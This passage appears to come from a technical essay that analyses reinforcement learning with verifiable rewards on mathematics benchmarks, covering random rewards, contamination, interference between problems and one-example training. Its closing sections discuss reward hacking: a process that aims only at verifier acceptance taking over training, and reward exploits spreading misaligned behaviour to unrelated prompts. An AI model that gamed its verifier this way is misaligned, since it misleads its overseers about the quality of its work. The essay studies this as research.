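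| A coin toss | 21.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points | 19.8 points |

The two versions differ by up to six points, so the order of the lower rows means little.

Conditioning can explain part of the gain in the last row. If the benchmark counts only boxed answers, a verifier that checks for a box rejects only outputs that would be marked wrong. If 22% of the starting model's outputs had no box, conditioning on a box would raise accuracy from 49.4% to 63.2%, which is the full gain in the paper.

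There is no such explanation for the coin toss. The gain also appeared only in certain models. The Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested mostly stayed level or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, where the model writes Python in its solution without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Prompting the untrained model to begin by solving the problem in Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

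This explains why more code would raise the score, but not why a random reward produces more code. If the updates were unbiased, the average share of answers with code over many runs would stay at 65%. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits the growth of a token's probability to 20% per batch. A token that starts at 0.9 can never rise that far, so the limit restricts only less likely tokens, and random updates favour what the model already tends to write. With clipping off, they found no robust gain, although some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but gave clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

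Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and accuracy often rose with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because it compares typical sizes. Under random rewards the unclipped part points in a random direction and averages to zero, so a much smaller correction that always pointed the same way could still have the larger effect over hundreds of steps.

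Their explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. They measure the loss as the credit a perfect verifier would give right answers minus the credit those answers actually receive. In a group of $G$ outputs with $n$ right answers, the expected loss is $n(G-n)/G$. A perfect verifier would give the right answers this same amount of credit, so under random rewards they receive zero credit on average, however strong the model is. The argument may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

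*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes these gains to contamination, the presence of the benchmark's problems in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean set of arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The results of Shao and colleagues partly support this explanation. On AIME 2024, the coin toss raised accuracy by 10.2 points and the true reward by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

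*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to identify the network layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

Chen and colleagues object that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because a distilled Llama model also improved under random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. That model is a poor test, since they report that both its base model and its teacher showed signs of contamination on the same benchmark. Contamination also doesn't settle the question about bias. Memorised answers could explain why a drift towards familiar text raises scores, but something in the training algorithm still has to cause the drift.

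Whatever causes the gain from coin-toss rewards, a coin-toss run is a useful control, because conditioning on success cannot account for any of that gain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the true reward beat the coin toss by only 7.7 points. Conditioning on right answers may account for more than 7.7 points, since its effect and the coin toss's may not be additive. Still, a large gain on this model and benchmark is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier.

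## One network trained on many prompts

The exact result derives each prompt's optimum separately. A language model, however, answers all prompts with one set of weights, so an update on one problem also changes its answers to others. Developers rely on this effect when they train on a few thousand problems and expect better answers to new ones, but it can also make the model fail problems it used to solve.

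### What the shared objective leaves open

Training maximises the average penalised reward over the training prompts. The identity from Korbak and colleagues holds for each prompt, so the average becomes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the weights, so training minimizes the average reverse KL to the prompts' separate optima. If one setting of the weights matches every optimum, that setting is the best, and everything proved for a single prompt holds for each training prompt. Otherwise, even the best weights miss some optima, and they may miss one by a lot if that lowers the average.

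Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight, which sets how often it answers in Python rather than prose. This rate is the same for every prompt, and the reference model uses Python and prose equally often.

| | Prose passes | Python passes | Success, half and half | Success, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Prompt B | 0% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 35% | 37.5% | 40% |

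With a negligible penalty, this network does best by always writing prose. Its average reward rises slightly, but it can no longer solve prompt B in any number of attempts. So pass@k on training problems can fall even at the exact optimum, without sampling noise or a bad optimiser, when a network has to make one choice for several prompts. A network that could use prose for A and Python for B would average 55% and still be able to solve both.

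The objective includes only the training prompts, so two networks that agree on all of them get the same score, however differently they behave on other prompts. The KL penalty also compares the network with the reference model only on training prompts. The network's behavior on new prompts depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the path of training.

### One choice of method for ten problems

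The numbers in this example are invented. A model solves mathematics problems by either a careful method or a shortcut. It uses the careful method 20% of the time and passes 90% of the time when it does. It uses the shortcut the other 80% of the time and passes 50% of the time. Conditioning on passing one problem raises the share of the careful method to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5} = 31\%.$$

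The increase is modest because the shortcut also passes often. If the model chooses its method separately for each problem, then conditioning on passing ten problems still gives a 31% probability that it used the careful method on any one of them. But if it chooses once for all ten, each pass is further evidence about that choice and multiplies the odds of the careful method by 1.8.

| Problems passed under one choice | Share of the careful method |
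|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 99% |

Shared weights may behave more like the second case. A habit such as checking each step probably depends on weights that the network uses for many problems, so training that strengthens the habit for one problem would likely strengthen it for similar ones too.

Gradient training doesn't pick a method once and test it ten times, though. Suppose the network has a single adjustable probability $p$ of using the careful method, the same for every prompt, and can't get better at either method. Its score on each prompt is $0.5 + 0.4p - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,0.2)$, and maximizing this multiplies the odds of the careful method by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, $p$ rises to 93%, about the same as when one choice of method passes seven problems. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't change $p$, because the objective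 averages both the reward and the penalty over prompts. Lowering $\beta$ raises $p$, as extra problems do in the table, and $p$ approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

A real network can also learn to carry out the shortcut better. Once the shortcut nearly always passes, the careful method no longer has an advantage and the shift toward it stops. The careful method's final share therefore depends on whether the network first learns to use it more often or to make the shortcut work. The shift could explain why Wen and colleagues saw sound reasoning become more common among passing outputs. Conditioning each prompt separately would not have changed the proportions among those outputs.

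### Interference between problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for cases where learning one problem damages another. Suppose the training algorithm makes a small update of size $\eta$ on output $y$ to prompt $x$, with a score of $A$ relative to the baseline. The log-probability of a solution $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$ then changes by about

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

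The dot product measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is negative, rewarding $y$ makes $y'$ less likely. If it is positive, penalizing a failed $y$ also makes $y'$ less likely, even when $y'$ is a correct solution to another problem.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They had the base model write four solutions to each training problem, then tracked how each update changed the probabilities of the correct ones. The average change became more negative during training, and the updates had increasingly large effects on problems outside the current batch. Over the same period, pass@1 rose on four test benchmarks, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

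The fall in log-probability conflicts with exact conditioning, which would raise the log-probability of every passing output to a training prompt. But if the model starts wording its solutions differently, a particular solution can become less likely even as the chance of solving the problem rises. Competition between solutions to the same problem also makes the rarer ones less likely, as in the five-output model, so the total fall over training doesn't have to come from training on other problems. The change after a single update is clearer evidence of the effect of other problems, because nearly all the tracked problems are outside any one batch.

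Nguyen and colleagues also report a strong correlation between interference and falling pass@128 across pairs of checkpoints. This is weaker evidence that interference causes the decline than it may seem, because both quantities drift steadily during training. Checkpoints further apart will tend to show larger changes in both, even if neither causes the other.

Their most concrete example resembles the network that had to choose between prose and Python. On the training problems, the Qwen2.5-Math models were initially less accurate when reasoning in code than in ordinary language, and training gradually eliminated the code reasoning. On Minerva, one of the test benchmarks, code had been more accurate, but the models stopped using it there as well. Coverage on Minerva fell from 70.7% to 65.1% for the 1.5B model and from 66.9% to 60.7% for the 7B model. Average accuracy on Minerva (pass@1)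 still rose, by 7 and 18 points respectively.

A remedy called SELF trains only on problems the model gets wrong when it always picks its most likely next token, and replaces the usual penalty with a forward KL from the base model. The table gives coverage at the largest number of attempts for two of the four benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2025: base | GRPO | SELF | Minerva: base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
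| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.8% | 64.1% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.6% | 58.6% | 72.0% | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 48.2% | 25.3% | 51.8% | 49.3% | 50.7% | 57.4% |

Across the four benchmarks, GRPO lowered coverage in 10 of 12 comparisons, while SELF had higher coverage than GRPO in all 12 and higher coverage than the base model in nine. SELF's pass@1 was usually close to GRPO's. These results make interference from easy problems a plausible cause of GRPO's lower coverage, but SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

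### Training on a single problem

Prompts are not separate, because training on one problem can improve the answers to others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, filling every batch with copies of one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model's score on MATH500 roughly doubled, to about the level it reached with 1,209 training problems.

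The correct answer to the problem is the cube root of 2048, or about 12.7, which the base model already gave in 58% of its samples. The answer key says 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. Correcting the key made little difference: the model scored 73.4% on MATH500 with the corrected key and 74.8% with the original. One easy problem with a wrong answer key can hardly have taught the model much mathematics.

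Wang and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from something simpler.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| One solved problem shown in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| 20 steps of a bonus for varied text, no reward | 63.4% |
| One problem, reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% |
| One problem, reward for the right answer | 72.8% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the right answer | 73.6% |

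A reward that ignores correctness achieves about four fifths of the gain from training on one problem. Before training, the model boxed its final answer as required on only about 60% of the MATH500 problems, and up to 40% of its responses ended in endless repetition. As with the reward for boxed answers in *Spurious Rewards*, conditioning on a box alone could account for much of the gain by raising the score to about 60%. Much of what the model learned from the single problem was therefore to finish an answer and box it, which helps on every other problem too. The remaining seven points or so need another explanation. Wang and colleagues think the problem encourages useful patterns of reasoning, and training on a simplified version that asked only for the cube root gave just 65.4%.

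The scores for all the trained models are inflated because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the test benchmarks. The gain also varied with the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by only five points, though it improved even less when trained on the full set.

On the training problem, the model ended up far from the filtered model. It passed nearly every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps after that. Eventually its solutions to the wind problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, which the base model would almost never write. The bonus for varied text probably encouraged this. The network still wrote normal solutions to test problems, so evidently it can answer other prompts well without closely matching the separate optimum on its training prompts.

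In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that training on one problem works only where the model is already strong, as measured by pass@k. They trained models for 300 steps on either one problem or a full training set.

| Model and test | Before | One selected problem | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
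| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |

Two randomly chosen mathematics problems did nearly as well as the selected one on MATH500, scoring 58.7% and 63.0%. Neither model could complete the Operation problems from partial text, so the Operation result suggests that memorised test problems aren't necessary.

The SynLogic row is less informative than it looks. The model initially failed every attempt at the selected logic puzzle, so there was little or nothing to reinforce. Wu and colleagues noticed this and tried two easier puzzles, which Qwen2.5-7B solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. It soon mastered both and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. That is better evidence that some gains carry over only to closely related prompts. Later work makes a broader claim: *One Sample to Rule Them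 All* reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines did better still. (*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, since a model may already be fairly strong in all these subjects.)

### A few changed tokens

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse but Critical* that these changes, though they affect many problems, leave most next-token predictions within an answer almost unchanged. The researchers took answers written by two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the trained and base models' next-token probabilities at each position. The two distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model.

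The few positions that changed mattered a great deal. Meng and colleagues generated the answer with one model but took the next token from the other wherever their predictions differed strongly.

| AIME 2024 | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with SimpleRL tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model with base tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
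| Base model with DAPO tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model with base tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Conditioning predicts sparse changes of this kind. By Russo's formula, a token's probability changes only to the extent that the token affects the chance of passing, and most tokens in a solution barely affect it. Even where the trained and base models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL.

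Sparse changes can still add up to a large change in the whole output. If the KL divergence between the models were only 0.1 nats at each of the 280 positions, the total would be 28 nats. Exact conditioning requires 2.5 nats for a problem the base model solves 8% of the time, and 13.8 nats for one it solves once in a million attempts. These were test problems, so the theorem doesn't limit the divergence on them, but DAPO probably changed the model's output much more than success required.

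In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an idea of what the extra changes are. On 120 AIME problems, they tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a version trained with GRPO, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid takes the trained model's most likely token wherever it differs from the base model's, about 4% of positions, and samples all other tokens from the base model. It scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the substitutions that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, in imitation of the trained model, cut its score to 4.5%.

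One of the changed tokens illustrates a choice shared by all problems. The trained model consistently began its answers with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied. Forcing the base model to begin this way raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, so "Alright" multiplied the chance of passing by about 1.3. If the base model opened with that word 1% of the time, conditioning each problem separately would raise this only to about 1.3%. If one choice of opening applied to all problems, conditioning on 17 passes would be enough to make "Alright" more likely than all other openings combined. The measured gain is uncertain (forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs), but with a smaller gain, separate conditioning would fall even further short of the trained model's consistent use of the word.

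With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid also solved more problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%). A mixture that took 92% of its whole answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model had the same pass@1 as the hybrid but solved only 61.5% with 256 attempts. These results suggest that most of the gain in accuracy doesn't require the loss of variety that came with it. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also has to run both models at every token.

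### When a process that aims at acceptance would win

The calculation for the careful method and the shortcut applies to any two ways of producing answers. For example, one process could try to do the task as intended, and another could work out what the verifier will accept and produce that. Suppose the first passes each problem with probability $b$ and the second with probability $a$. If a single choice between them applies to all $n$ problems, conditioning on passing them all multiplies the odds of the second process by $(a/b)^n$. The table starts with these odds at one in a million.

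| Acceptance-seeking process passes | Intended process passes | Problems needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 21 |
| 99% | 90% | 145 |
| 99% | 98% | 1,361 |
| 90% | 90% | never |

The acceptance-seeking process needs some prior weight and a higher pass rate, but a small advantage in pass rate is enough if the same choice governs thousands of training problems. A verifier that accepts wrong answers could obviously provide this advantage. Even with a perfect verifier, the process might pass more often because it follows the required format more closely or checks its work more thoroughly, in which case its answers would be right.

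The table probably makes the takeover look too easy. It holds the intended process's pass rate fixed, although training raises it, and the advantage disappears once both processes nearly always pass. A process with a prior weight of one in a million would also hardly ever appear in training samples, so it would have to develop in stages from something more common, such as a habit of guessing what the tests check. In their disagreement, Christiano argues from the pass rates, while Turner doubts that training would reach and reinforce such a process.

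The calculation also assumes that a network contains distinct processes, each with a prior weight. Nobody has a way to read such weights from a network, so the calculation shows what would have to be true but not how likely that is.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from accepted exploits

*Shallow Beliefs* reports that learning to exploit a verifier changes a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. Scores on tests of misaligned behaviour rose when models began to exploit their rewards, but not in runs that never learned to do so. The timing makes exploitation a likely cause, although runs that discover exploits may differ in other ways too.

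*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents exploiting the reward as acceptable. A model that exploits the reward is then behaving as it should. Models trained with such prompts still learned the exploits, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned them.

The conditioned-prior view explains this naturally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99% of the text a model learned from comes from cooperative authors and 1% from authors who ignore their instructions. If the second kind is 100 times as likely to cheat on a test, seeing an author cheat raises the chance that they are of that kind from 1% to about 50%. If the prompt says that exploiting the test is fine, both kinds may do it equally often, in which case the chance stays at 1%. Because all prompts share the same weights, a shift towards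 the second kind of author would also show up on prompts unrelated to tests.

A simple reward-pursuing view has more trouble explaining these results. The verifier accepts the same exploits with or without the new prompt, so if training selected only for the pursuit of acceptance, the wording should matter little. It is also unclear why a model that pursues reward would misbehave in an evaluation where misbehaving earns nothing. A defender could reply that the new prompt makes exploitation a way of following instructions, so training strengthens obedience instead of the pursuit of reward. This reply is close to Turner's account.

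Another result in *Shallow Beliefs* is hard to explain on the conditioned-prior view. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents intended to instil the belief that exploiting rewards is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief much more often than the base model, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, and described its own exploits more favourably. But the documents did not protect it from becoming misaligned when it learned to exploit rewards. If training on exploits spreads misbehaviour because of what exploits imply about the author, a model with this belief should have become less misaligned. Perhaps, as the title suggests, the belief was shallow, and affected what the model said about exploits more than how training on them changed it.

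On the training prompts, a model that pursues acceptance and a model conditioned on success should both produce outputs that pass, including exploits if the verifier accepts them and the model can find them. The two should differ most clearly when the rule for acceptance changes. A model that pursues acceptance should use a newly described exploit even if it conflicts with the user's request and resembles nothing that passed in training, whereas a conditioned model should use it only if the kind of author it has learned to imitate would. This test might still not distinguish them, because the reference distribution includes text about people and machines that pursue rewards, and a model conditioned on enough exploits might imitate such a person or machine.
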